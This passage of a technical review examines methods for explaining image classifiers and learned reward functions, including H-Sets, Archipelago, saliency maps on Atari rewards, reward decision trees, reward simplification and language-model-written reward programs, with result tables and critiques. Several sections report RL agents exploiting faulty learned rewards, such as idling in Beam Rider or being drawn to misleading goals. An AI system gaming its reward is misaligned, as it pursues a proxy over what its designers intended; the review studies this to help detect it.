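Most image networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Mehrotra and colleagues replace the kinks between the linear pieces with a smooth approximation, so their search finds interactions in a slightly different network.

A group of 2,000 has far too many subgroups to examine, so the method samples between 50 and 100. For each sampled subgroup T, it moves from the blank picture to the photograph and averages

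|gradient · direction of T|,

where the direction of T is the change from blank to photograph within T, scaled to length 1. It then adds the results.

Mehrotra and colleagues describe this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but it leaves out the alternating signs that subtract the effects of smaller groups. For example, if the score is x₁ + x₂, with both pixels at 1 and a blank value of zero, the pixels don't interact and the pair's dividend is zero. The H-Sets formula counts each subgroup once and gives 1 + 1 + 1.41 = 3.41. Mehrotra and colleagues also claim that the group scores never add up to more than the change in the class score, but that change is only 2 here. Because the formula takes absolute values, it also counts evidence against the class as importance. The resulting map is better understood as showing where the score is sensitive than as measuring interactions.

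### Fidelity and running time

To test fidelity, Mehrotra and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels step by step, filled the gaps with noisy mixtures of the neighbouring pixels, and recorded how much the classifier's performance dropped on average. A larger drop means the method found pixels the classifier needed. They used 1,000 correctly classified photographs for each test.

The comparison includes three other methods. CAFO looks for a small set of pixel changes that would most increase the classifier's error. MoXI reveals an image patch by patch, each time choosing the patch that most raises the classifier's confidence. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the image with its activity on a reference image and attributes the difference to individual pixels.

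| Photographs and network | Integrated Gradients | Archipelago | CAFO | MoXI | DeepLIFT | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
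| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

H-Sets came first in six of the eight rows, and DeepLIFT, which ignores interactions, came first in the other two. On the bird photographs, H-Sets was only 0.02 to 0.05 ahead of Integrated Gradients. CASO, which adds second derivatives to CAFO, matched CAFO to two decimal places in every row. Accounting for interactions evidently did little to improve some of these scores.

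It is also unclear how much of H-Sets' lead comes from the interactions it finds. When Mehrotra and colleagues started the search from random pixels instead of the ones Integrated Gradients chose, the score for VGG on birds fell from 0.65 to 0.50. With random starting pixels, H-Sets scored lower than Integrated Gradients alone on three of the four bird networks. Varying the threshold for second derivatives between 0.1 and 0.8 barely changed the results, and groups of 250 pixel values did slightly better than groups of 2,000. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that which pixels the second derivatives select matters little if the starting pixels are good. Growing groups of the same size from the same starting pixels without second derivatives would be a useful control.

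The removal test can't show whether the marked pixels interact, because it only measures whether they matter. One could test for an interaction by hiding part of a group and checking whether the remaining pixels lose their effect.

Another test checked whether the average importance of a random set of pixels predicted how much the class score changed when those pixels were hidden. The correlations for H-Sets ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 and were mostly below 0.13. The other methods were generally no better, so none of these maps reliably predicts the effect of hiding an arbitrary part of the image.

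When the researchers trained a digit classifier on pictures with a small decoy patch that gave away the answer, H-Sets found this known fault by marking the patch. However, finding a patch that is informative by itself doesn't require detecting interactions.

According to the supplement to *H-Sets*, the method took 23.6 seconds to explain one ImageNet photograph with VGG, compared with 0.13 for Integrated Gradients, 9.4 for Archipelago and 20.5 for MoXI. With MobileNet, H-Sets took 46 seconds. At the VGG speeds, 1,000 photographs would take H-Sets about six and a half hours and Integrated Gradients about two minutes. H-Sets is therefore fast enough for checking a sample of photographs, but not for monitoring every frame an agent sees during training.

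### What a search through pairs can miss

H-Sets and Archipelago build large groups from pairs, on the grounds that if several features interact, every pair among them interacts too. This holds across all of a function's possible inputs, but a pair may show no interaction in the images a method tests.

Suppose a score is 1 when at least two of three clues are clearly visible, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph that clearly shows all three, a slight change to any pixel leaves the score at 1. Every second derivative is therefore zero, and H-Sets finds nothing, even though hiding any two clues would change the score to 0. Mehrotra and colleagues recognise that second derivatives vanish where a score has levelled off, so they don't use these derivatives to score groups, but H-Sets still uses them to search for groups.

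As the paper defines it, the search also keeps only pairs with a positive second derivative. It would miss two clues that can stand in for each other, since such pairs typically have a negative second derivative. The sorting robot's reward is the product of three signs, so the search would find no pairs if all three were negative.

Archipelago would catch both the two-of-three rule and the product of three signs, because it makes large changes and squares the results. Tsang and colleagues also tried functions containing an effect that appears only when 20 features all have particular values. Four other pair-detection methods ranked the interacting pairs about as well as chance, scoring between 0.48 and 0.56. This is expected of methods that set the remaining features at random, since the other 18 would all have the required values about once in 262,000 tries. Archipelago scored a perfect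 1.0, but the researchers had designed these functions to suit the two settings it tests.

It would miss a group of six features that has an effect only when three are visible and the other three are filled, because every pair shows zero in both settings. Tsang and colleagues consider such groups unlikely. When they added more random settings on real networks, the list of top pairs soon stabilised, which gives this view some support.

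Merging causes the opposite error. The function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ contains only pair interactions, and a GA2M could show it exactly with two heatmaps. But the pairs share x₂, so Archipelago would merge them into a group of three. A group of 2,000 pixel values in H-Sets is therefore not evidence that the network combines more than two of them at once.

### Filling in absent pixels

Any method that hides pixels has to replace them with something, and the choice of replacement can change which groups appear to interact. Suppose a score is the product of two pixels' brightness values, and both pixels are white (1) in the photograph. The table gives the dividends for three replacements.

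| Filler | Each pixel alone | The pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| White (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row uses the same classifier and photograph. With black filler, the score comes entirely from an interaction, and with grey filler it comes mostly from single pixels. With white filler, no pixel or group contributes to the score, because replacing a white pixel with white changes nothing. Likewise, with black filler, the pixels in a penguin's black back could not belong to any group with a non-zero dividend.

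H-Sets and Archipelago both use an all-zero image as the baseline, which is black or close to mid-grey depending on how the network scales its inputs. A photograph with large blank areas is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the blanks may distort its output. Mehrotra and colleagues filled gaps from neighbouring pixels in their fidelity test because blanking pixels can introduce artefacts, but they still measure each group's importance relative to a blank image.

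One could draw the missing pixels from other photographs, or generate plausible ones that fit the visible part. These are the interventional and observational options for SHAP, and they have the drawbacks described earlier. If a program replaces a hidden beak with another plausible beak, the score may hardly change even though the network relies on the beak. None of these fillers is correct for every purpose, so researchers should report which one they used. A group that appears with several fillers is more trustworthy than one that appears with only one.

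### The claim that only a few groups matter

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued since *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) that well-trained networks use only a small number of interactions. If so, a short list of groups of interacting pixels could describe almost everything a network does with an image.

The fullest argument comes from Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*. They prove that few dividends can be large under three conditions:

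- No group with more than M features has any effect.
- On average, the network is more confident when more of the input is visible.
- Confidence doesn't fall too fast as features disappear. With m′ features visible, the average score must be at least (m′/m)ᵖ times the average with m visible, for some constant p.

If p = 1, for example, hiding half the features can reduce the average score by at most half. Under such a limit, unless positive and negative effects nearly cancel, the number of large dividends of each order grows roughly as nᵖ for n features, while the number of possible groups grows exponentially.

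Ren and colleagues tested this mainly on text. They took 1,000 sentences, chose ten words from each as features, and computed all 1,024 dividends for three language models. On average, between 29 and 51 dividends per sentence were larger than 5% of the largest. The values of p were around 0.9 to 1.5, and between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the condition on rising confidence. The sentences that didn't meet it had more large dividends, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024.

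They also report that a few dividends dominate in several image networks, including ones that recognise a handwritten 3 or detect eyeglasses. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) found about 20 to 80 large dividends per input across several kinds of data, and *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports the same general pattern.

This is good evidence for inputs divided into about ten parts, but it is hard to extend to photographs because nobody can compute every dividend for 196 patches. If p were still 1.5, nᵖ would be about 2,700 for each order, a tiny fraction of the possible groups but far too many to read. Even 30 to 50 groups are a lot to read in an explanation of a ten-word input.

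A model can also have few interactions without those interactions being low-order. When Ren and colleagues compared the number of large dividends with the theoretical limit, they set M to 9, which excludes only the group of all ten features. They did find that high-order effects in the language models were usually close to zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) repeats the three conditions and defends the first by arguing that very high-order patterns are over-fitted and a well-trained network is unlikely to learn them. This argument is plausible for ten words but much less so for single pixels, since even a small eye or beak covers dozens of pixels.

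Ren and colleagues list cases in which the claim fails, such as judging whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd. A more natural case is a network that recognises sky if any of several patches is blue. With ten patches, all 1,023 groups have a dividend of +1 or −1 when every patch is blue, although a person can state the rule in one sentence. Ren and colleagues suggest treating such a rule as a single concept and removing it before looking for other groups. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that a changed extraction method gave fewer large interactions than the original dividends. The number of groups a network appears to use therefore depends partly on how one defines and extracts them.

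The number of interactions found may also depend on the filler. Ren and colleagues mention earlier work that used the sparsity of interactions to choose the filler for Shapley values. If researchers choose a filler because it gives few interactions, that choice is part of the reason they find few.

A large dividend also need not mean anything to a person. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), which builds on this work, states that no theory ensures that these groups match human concepts. In one of Ren and colleagues' clearer examples, a network that classifies 3D shapes usually treats a motorbike's light and front wheel together as positive evidence. But the features in that example were parts that people had already labelled, so the group was meaningful from the start.

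### One picture or the whole function

The earlier example gave a reward of 1 for a cross of five bright pixels anywhere in the picture, which here is a 10 by 10 grid. If a picture has one cross on a black background and the filler is also black, the only non-zero dividend is the one for the five pixels of the cross. This explains that picture's reward perfectly, which no set of curves and heatmaps could do. But the group changes if the cross moves, and there are 64 places it could be. If there is no cross, every dividend is zero, and the reader gets no hint of what would earn a reward.

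A person could guess the rule from several explained images, but the guess might be wrong for images that nobody explained. Explanations of single images can reveal faults in a learned reward but can't rule them out, even if every explanation looks right.

One alternative is to build the important groups into an additive model, so that each term applies to every input. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) first train an ordinary network and measure its interactions with a version of Archipelago. To avoid searching every combination, they consider a larger group only if at least half of its subgroups have passed a threshold. They then train a new model with a small network for each selected group.

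They tested the method on seven tabular datasets with 8 to 90 features, but not on images. The first five rows below show errors, where lower is better. The last two show how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where higher is better.

| Data | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to groups of five | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
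| Bike rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| Californian house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Year of a song | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Deaths in hospital | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson detection | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

Groups of up to five features were enough to beat the unrestricted network on five of the seven tables. The bike result is less impressive than it looks, because the unrestricted network barely outperformed single-feature curves, whereas the network in Enouen and Liu's later study clearly outperformed a GAM. For songs and the Higgs boson, they conclude that interactions among more than five features must matter. The search may also have missed some smaller groups, or the small networks may have been too limited to fit them.

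Kim, Choi and Kim (2022), in *Higher-order Neural Additive Models*, avoid searching for groups by including every group up to a chosen size, using a formula whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of features. They too tested only on tabular data, with ten datasets, and their main results use pairs of features.

The main difficulty with photographs is that pixels have no fixed meaning, and neither design overcomes it. Enouen and Liu leave computer vision to future work. H-Sets can work with pixels because it finds groups separately for each photograph, but this also means that its groups don't describe the classifier as a whole.

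### Whether people understand the groups

Neither Tsang and colleagues nor Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether people could use the groups. Tsang and colleagues evaluated Archipelago using labels that people had already attached to words and pictures. Mehrotra and colleagues measured how concentrated each map was and treated concentration as a sign that people would understand the map, although a map that marked a single meaningless pixel would get the best possible score.

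Even an accurate map doesn't show how the pixels in a group interact, which is what a reader most needs to know. If it marks a bird's beak and crest as one group, the classifier might respond only when both are present, respond when either is, or treat one differently depending on the other. A GA2M's heatmap distinguishes these cases by giving the output for each combination of values, and so would the small table of dividends for the cardinal.

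A user study could check this by showing some people the pixel groups and others only single-pixel scores, then asking everyone to predict how hiding the beak, the crest or both changes the classifier's score. Unlike the removal test, the study would measure whether seeing the groups helps people understand how the pixels work together.

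## Rewards learned from images: saliency maps, trees, counterfactuals and code

The searches for interacting pixels described so far covered classifiers and language models. Researchers studying rewards learned from images have used other tools, starting with saliency maps.

### What saliency maps revealed in a gridworld and two games

Michaud and colleagues applied saliency maps to learned rewards for a gridworld and for Atari games. They trained each network to predict the true reward on recordings of an expert agent, which should be easier than learning the reward from noisy human choices. Some of the networks still learned unintended rules.

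In the gridworld described earlier, a goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it. The true rule needs the pictures from both before and after each move, but the gradient maps were bright almost only on the later picture. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible anywhere in the later picture, and 1 otherwise. Both rules fit the training data, in which the goal disappears only when the agent covers it.

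They checked this guess with handmade pictures.

| Handmade case | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | Strongly negative |

The last result suggests that the network was computing roughly 1 minus the number of visible goals, which is a sum of one-pixel terms. This faulty rule may therefore be close to a GAM, even though the true rule needs pair terms. If so, a GAM fitted to the network's outputs would have had two curves, one per corner, each dropping by 1 at the goal's shade, and a reader could have spotted the fault from them. The match isn't exact, because with two goals visible the sum would be −1, but the network's output was only slightly negative.

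For the Atari games, the network took the latest four frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, as input and predicted whether the player had just scored. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, occlusion maps mainly marked the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they mainly marked the score display. Seaquest updates the display as soon as the player scores, so the network only had to detect that some digits had changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late for the network to use. Removing the display left the Breakout reward the same but made the Seaquest reward much noisier.

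They also tried Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Shapley values and a further attribution method, and found that all of them performed poorly on these rewards.

### Why a marked change may not matter

A saliency map shows what changes the reward, but someone checking a reward mainly needs to know what would change the agent's behaviour. Michaud and colleagues tested the gridworld reward in a new version with goals in both corners. The reward model's outputs were wrong in this version, about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet an agent trained on these outputs did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, because standing on a goal still scored higher than being anywhere else.

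The Atari results show a similar mismatch. The table gives the true score agents reached after training on each reward. Every learned reward came from frames that included the display.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
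| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Hiding the Seaquest score removed the pixels that mattered most to the learned reward. Both agents did worse with the score hidden, but the gap between them narrowed.

Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes every gradient 1,000 times larger without affecting the best policy. But if the two best states have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, swapping those rewards changes each by only 0.01 and may send the agent to a different state. Saliency maps treat all changes in output as equally important, as does the squared error that Tan and colleagues minimised when they distilled networks into additive models. An additive copy of a reward could therefore have a tiny error and still rank the wrong state first.

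A fault that is harmless in one environment can be disastrous in another. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. Their gridworld reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward. They call saliency maps conservative because the maps flag many irrelevant changes along with the major ones, but warn that the maps can also miss problems and give a false sense of security.

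More recent tools examine the inside of the reward network. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for reward models that score text. In their last step, these models multiply an internal state by a fixed list of weights to produce a single number, the reward. In a transformer, that internal state is the sum of contributions from different parts of the network, apart from a final rescaling, so one can calculate how much each part added to the reward. Its developers tested the library on two large reward models, using about 695 pairs of answers for each.

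The same arithmetic would work for an image reward with this kind of final layer. It would produce a sum, but each term would come from a part of the network and could depend on every pixel. A reader would still have to find out what each part responds to.

### A decision tree over pixels

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, built the reward as a decision tree from the start. An ordinary decision tree sends each input left or right at every branching point, or node, until it reaches a leaf with a fixed reward. Kalra and Brown's tree makes these choices by degrees, so that they could train it with the same methods as a neural network. For an input with features x₁ to xₙ, the probability of going left at a node is

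p = σ(β(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)),

where σ converts any number into a probability, β controls how sharp the decision is, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. If the first node sends a picture left with probability 0.9 and the next one does so with probability 0.8, the picture reaches the leftmost leaf with probability 0.72. The reward is

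r(x) = Σ (probability of reaching the leaf) × (reward at the leaf),

added up over all the leaves. Kalra and Brown fitted the tree to comparisons between trajectories, with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips.

This soft version of the reward mixes all the leaves. The hard version uses only the most probable leaf, so a person can trace each reward to a few left-or-right decisions.

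A node of this kind is an additive model with a logit link, and a picture of its weights describes it completely. Interactions come from multiplying probabilities along a path, which works like "and", so the tree can express "cleaned the table and broke nothing" with two nodes, and each further condition takes one more node. But with images, each condition is a weighted sum over all the pixels, and a person still has to work out what that sum detects.

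The first test used two named measurements, cart position and pole angle, instead of images. In CartPole, a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. The true reward is 1 if the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. The training data came from an agent that moved at random, and the pole usually fell long before the cart got near the edge. Kalra and Brown plotted each node's routing probability as a heatmap of position and angle. The tree had learned to reward small pole angles but had no clear boundary for the cart's position.

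In the second test, each cell of a grid contained a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and the reward for being in the cell was the digit's value. To display a node, the researchers switched on one pixel at a time in a blank image and recorded how the routing probability changed. With the digits 0 to 3, three nodes were enough. The first separated 1 and 2 from 0 and 3. Another separated 1 from 2, and its heatmap showed the upright stroke of a 1 against the curves of a 2.

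The table compares agents trained on the trees with agents trained on neural network rewards. CartPole scores are out of 200 steps, and digit scores are percentages of the best possible return. The Atari scores average the middle half of the results, and the tree figures come from the better of two training variants.

| Task | Tree, soft | Tree, hard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
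| CartPole, start near the edge | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| Digits 0 to 3 | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Breakout | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

The tree's lead in ordinary CartPole probably means little, because three of the ten agents trained on the neural reward seem to have lost skills they had already learned. When the cart started near the edge of the track, agents trained on either learned reward failed, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 172.0. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, since nothing looks wrong until the starting position changes. The neural network's reward has only two inputs, so one could plot it as a single heatmap and see the same fault before training. Kalra and Brown therefore overstate the tree's advantage when they argue that the fault was visible in the tree before any agent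 had trained on it, but in the network only afterwards.

The digits are a better test because no single plot can show a function of 784 pixels. But they are all centred and similar in size, so a pixel's position means nearly the same thing in every picture. Kalra and Brown found the 15-node tree for ten digits hard to interpret, although its soft version performed about as well as the neural network.

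### What the trees showed in Atari games

Weighted sums of pixels are too limited for Atari frames, so Kalra and Brown put a small convolutional layer inside each tree node. A picture of the weights no longer explains such a node, so they sorted game frames by the probability that the node sends them left and looked at the frames with the highest and lowest probabilities.

In Breakout, the tree separated frames with many missing bricks from frames with few. It seemed to reward gaps in the wall, and the researchers found no sign that it detected the ball hitting a brick, which is what earns points. Rewarding gaps works well at first, because the agent makes them by hitting bricks. But clearing the wall brings up a new one, so an agent that maximised this reward might leave the last brick in place.

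In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the tree gave a reward of 1 to frames in which the player seemed about to hit an enemy and 0 to frames with the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy. The screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and Kalra and Brown suggest that the tree failed to distinguish the two flashes. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Agents trained on the neural network reward did the same, so the fault was not specific to trees, but only in the trees was it visible before the agents were trained.

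The warning depends on people interpreting the frames correctly. Two frames from opposite ends of the ordering differ in many ways, and frames with more missing bricks also come from later in the game. Applying the tree to pairs of frames altered to differ only in the flash, much as Michaud and colleagues altered the gridworld, would test the explanation directly.

The hard version of the tree is easier to read, but it did worse than the soft version on both games and both sets of digits. Kalra and Brown suspect that the hard version gives agents too little guidance. A tree with four leaves can output only four different rewards, so small improvements often earn no extra reward. The soft version does reward small improvements, but each of its outputs depends on every node.

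### Replacing a reward with a simpler equivalent

Michaud and colleagues concluded that rewards may need their own interpretability methods. Jenner and Gleave (2022) developed one in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*. Their method adds a term of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, which doesn't change the best policy. It searches for the function Φ that makes the resulting reward as simple as possible, then plots that reward.

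Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and the goal. At each step the agent stays put or moves to a neighbouring square, and it earns 1 whenever it ends a step on the goal. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.2 |
| A to B | 0 | 1.1 |
| B to A | 0 | −0.8 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.1 |
| B to goal | 1 | 2.0 |
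| Goal to B | 0 | −0.9 |
| Stay at goal | 1 | 1.0 |

Both columns lead to the same best policy, but the first is easier to read. The absolute values in the first column add up to 2, and those in the second add up to 6.1. No choice of Φ gives a total below 2, so a search for the smallest total starting from the second column would recover the first.

Jenner and Gleave measured simplicity by this total, averaged over steps, and separately by how much the reward changes from one step to the next. They tried both measures on a 10 by 10 gridworld, where they could plot the reward for every possible move. When they disguised a simple reward by adding such terms, even random ones, the method recovered something close to the original.

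Learned rewards were harder to simplify. The researchers fitted rewards for the same gridworld to artificial comparisons and, separately, to demonstrations. After simplification, the rewards from comparisons were still noisy and the goal was only somewhat easier to see, while those from demonstrations were further from the true reward. In mountain car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the method made the learned rewards clearly simpler but left some noise. The method had removed most of the terms added to the true reward, so the remaining noise was probably error in what the network had learned. Noise that the method fails to remove could therefore be a sign of a poor reward.

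The inputs were positions and speeds, not images. Jenner and Gleave judged the results by looking at the plots. They note that two equivalent rewards can differ in how easily an agent learns from them, so an agent trained on the original may behave differently from one trained on the simplified version.

The approach could also help with additive explanations, since Φ terms can hide a simple sum. Jenner and Gleave note that different plots need different measures of simplicity. For curves and heatmaps, a natural measure would be the distance to the nearest GA2M. If the search found a close match, a reader could study the GA2M instead of the original. Jenner and Gleave did not try this, and for images Φ would have to be a network that takes pixels as input.

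The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends checking a learned reward with Jenner and Gleave's method or, alternatively, by observing the resulting policy. Kim, Jang and Han (2025) used the same equivalence in *VRAIL* to help an agent learn. Their Φ is linear or quadratic in named features of the state, so a person can read its weights. In a simple taxi game, the weights showed that having the passenger on board was an important subgoal. Like a GA2M, a quadratic Φ has only terms of one or two features, so the limits of low-order models also apply to it.

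### Comparing two courses of action

One can also explain a reward by showing which behaviour gets a higher reward. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Jan Wehner, Frans Oliehoek and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert show part of an agent's recorded behaviour next to an alternative that starts from the same state, with the average reward for each. In their example, a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane. A viewer might conclude that the reward discourages swerving, or that it discourages getting close to the other lane.

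To choose the alternative, the method scores each candidate on six criteria and adds up the scores with adjustable weights:

- The two rewards should differ a lot.
- The two courses of action should be similar.
- The pair should show something that earlier pairs did not.
- It should start at a point where the agent strongly prefers some actions.
- The alternative should be something that an agent trained on the reward might do.
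- Both should be short.

Wehner and colleagues compared three ways of generating alternatives. The most thorough method searches a tree of possible actions and took about 15 seconds per explanation. A faster method, which took about 5 seconds, deviates from the recorded actions for a few steps and then follows the agent's usual policy. The third method picks actions at random.

The test environment was a gridworld of a burning building. The agent earned 10 for each of seven people it saved and 1 for each step it spent using a fire extinguisher. The researchers fitted a neural network reward to 1,000 demonstrations with AIRL, the adversarial method used in the intensive care study, and then explained that reward.

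The evaluation used a second neural network instead of people. The network learned from 800 explanations and then predicted the rewards for new behaviour. Its predictions were most accurate when the explanations came from the tree search, but their correlation with the actual rewards was never above about 0.60, so they accounted for at most about 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest several causes, including too few explanations and noise in the reward, which often differed between apparently similar situations.

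The stand-in network may be a poor guide to what helps people. It learned more when the method gave more weight to large differences in reward, but favoring short explanations more had little effect or even hurt its learning. The researchers point out that people can only think about a few differences at a time, so short explanations may matter more to them than to the network.

The stand-in received 46 features that the researchers had designed, such as the number of people saved and the average distance to the nearest person, rather than the gridworld itself. Meaningful measurements like these suit a GAM. It would be useful to fit a GAM to the same features and see whether it predicts the rewards any worse than the stand-in does.

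A single pair of trajectories can't show an interaction. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning the table without breaking anything and 0 for cleaning it but breaking a glass. The viewer learns that breaking a glass lowers the reward by 1 when the table is clean, but not whether it would do the same if the table were dirty. Finding out requires all four combinations of clean or dirty table and broken or unbroken glass, as in the test that Archipelago applies to pairs of features. With five conditions there are 32 combinations, and the method would have to select which to show.

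### A reward written as a program

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, had a language model write the reward as Python code. The method needs examples of expert behaviour and of other behaviour, and it works in three phases:

1. The language model studies some of the examples and writes a set of reward programs.
2. It repeatedly revises the better programs. Each time, it sees the current code, some states for which the code does badly, and the rewards the code gives them. The method keeps the programs that best separate expert states from the rest.
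3. An agent trains on the best program. Its behaviour joins the examples of non-expert behaviour, which can reveal loopholes, and the revision starts again.

The method scores a program by using the program's output as the reward in AIRL's discriminator. The score is the average of log D over the expert states plus the average of log(1 − D) over the other states, where D is the discriminator's probability that a state came from the expert. Code has no gradient, so the language model has to propose changes to the program.

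Code can express the rules that low-order additive models could not. One of the published programs, for a gridworld called BabyAI, gives a reward of 100 if the square directly in front of the agent contains an object of the right kind and colour. Otherwise it gives 1/(1 + distance to the nearest such object). The reward depends jointly on where the agent is, which way it faces and what is in every square, so a GA2M could not represent it. A few lines of code can, by searching the whole grid for the object. For code, the length of the rule matters much more than the number of features that interact.

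The table shows how often agents completed some of the BabyAI tasks after training on three kinds of reward. GAIL, an adversarial method that learns a neural network reward, used 2,000 demonstrations per task, compared with eight for GRACE.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open a door at a given location | 39% | 40% | 100% |
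| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Put two balls in the right rooms (new) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training an agent with GRACE's reward program can work better than training it with the true reward, because the true reward is given only when the agent succeeds, while the program also rewards getting closer to success.

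The comparison with GAIL is uneven, however, because GAIL's reward network took pictures of the grid as input, while the GRACE programs received a table listing the type, colour and state of the object in each square. GAIL therefore had to learn to recognise objects as well as what to do with them.

Sapora and colleagues invented the last three tasks because the language model's training data might have included the code for the public tasks. GRACE did poorly on all three. Two are uninformative because agents trained on the true reward also failed. On the third, matching a door to a key, GRACE did less than half as well as the true reward. The strong results therefore all come from tasks whose code was public, and they may partly reflect the model's training on that code.

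The programs ranked expert states above the others perfectly on the examples for every BabyAI task, but this did not guarantee a good reward. For the task with two balls, the method sometimes returned a program that rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. For the task with two doors, it often proposed a reward that ignored which door the agent opened first. Sapora and colleagues say that adding a suitable counterexample easily fixes such errors.

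The researchers also tested GRACE on simulated robots, with lists of numbers as inputs. With 200 demonstrations, its programs led to higher average returns than GAIL and AIRL on three robots, although the margins were often small compared with the variation between runs. On the humanoid, the most complex robot, the better GRACE version reached 5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL and 6,512 for AIRL. The researchers suspect that the language model interprets long lists of numbers poorly.

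### Reading the code

Sapora and colleagues publish these programs in part, and the programs themselves are the evidence that people can understand them. One program, which rewards an agent for setting a timer on a phone, has more than 200 lines, most of which search text for numbers and button labels. A careful reader can learn things from it that no saliency map would show. The program gives the full reward of 100 as soon as the right digits are on the screen, whether or not the timer has started, which is correct only if the user just wanted the time entered. It also searches the user's request for digits and defaults to one minute if it finds none, so it would treat "half an hour" as 60 seconds.

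To find the second problem, a reader has to follow a function through several steps, and could easily miss it. A study could test whether people find planted errors more easily in such programs or in the curves of a GAM for the same task.

None of the GRACE rewards reads pixels. In BabyAI and on the phone, the language model saw pictures while it wrote the code, but the finished code read the table of objects or the phone's text description of its screen. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code is poorly suited to raw images and give "navigate to the cat" as an example of a reward that would be hard to write.

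They suggest letting the code call a trained object detector, or including a small neural network for the part that is hard to code. The line that rewards being close to a cat would then be easy to read, but the detector would raise the same problem as the concept encoders described earlier. If the detector also responded to dogs or cushions, the agent could collect the reward without finding a cat. Someone would have to test the detector separately, for instance with edited pairs of pictures like those of Klotz and colleagues.
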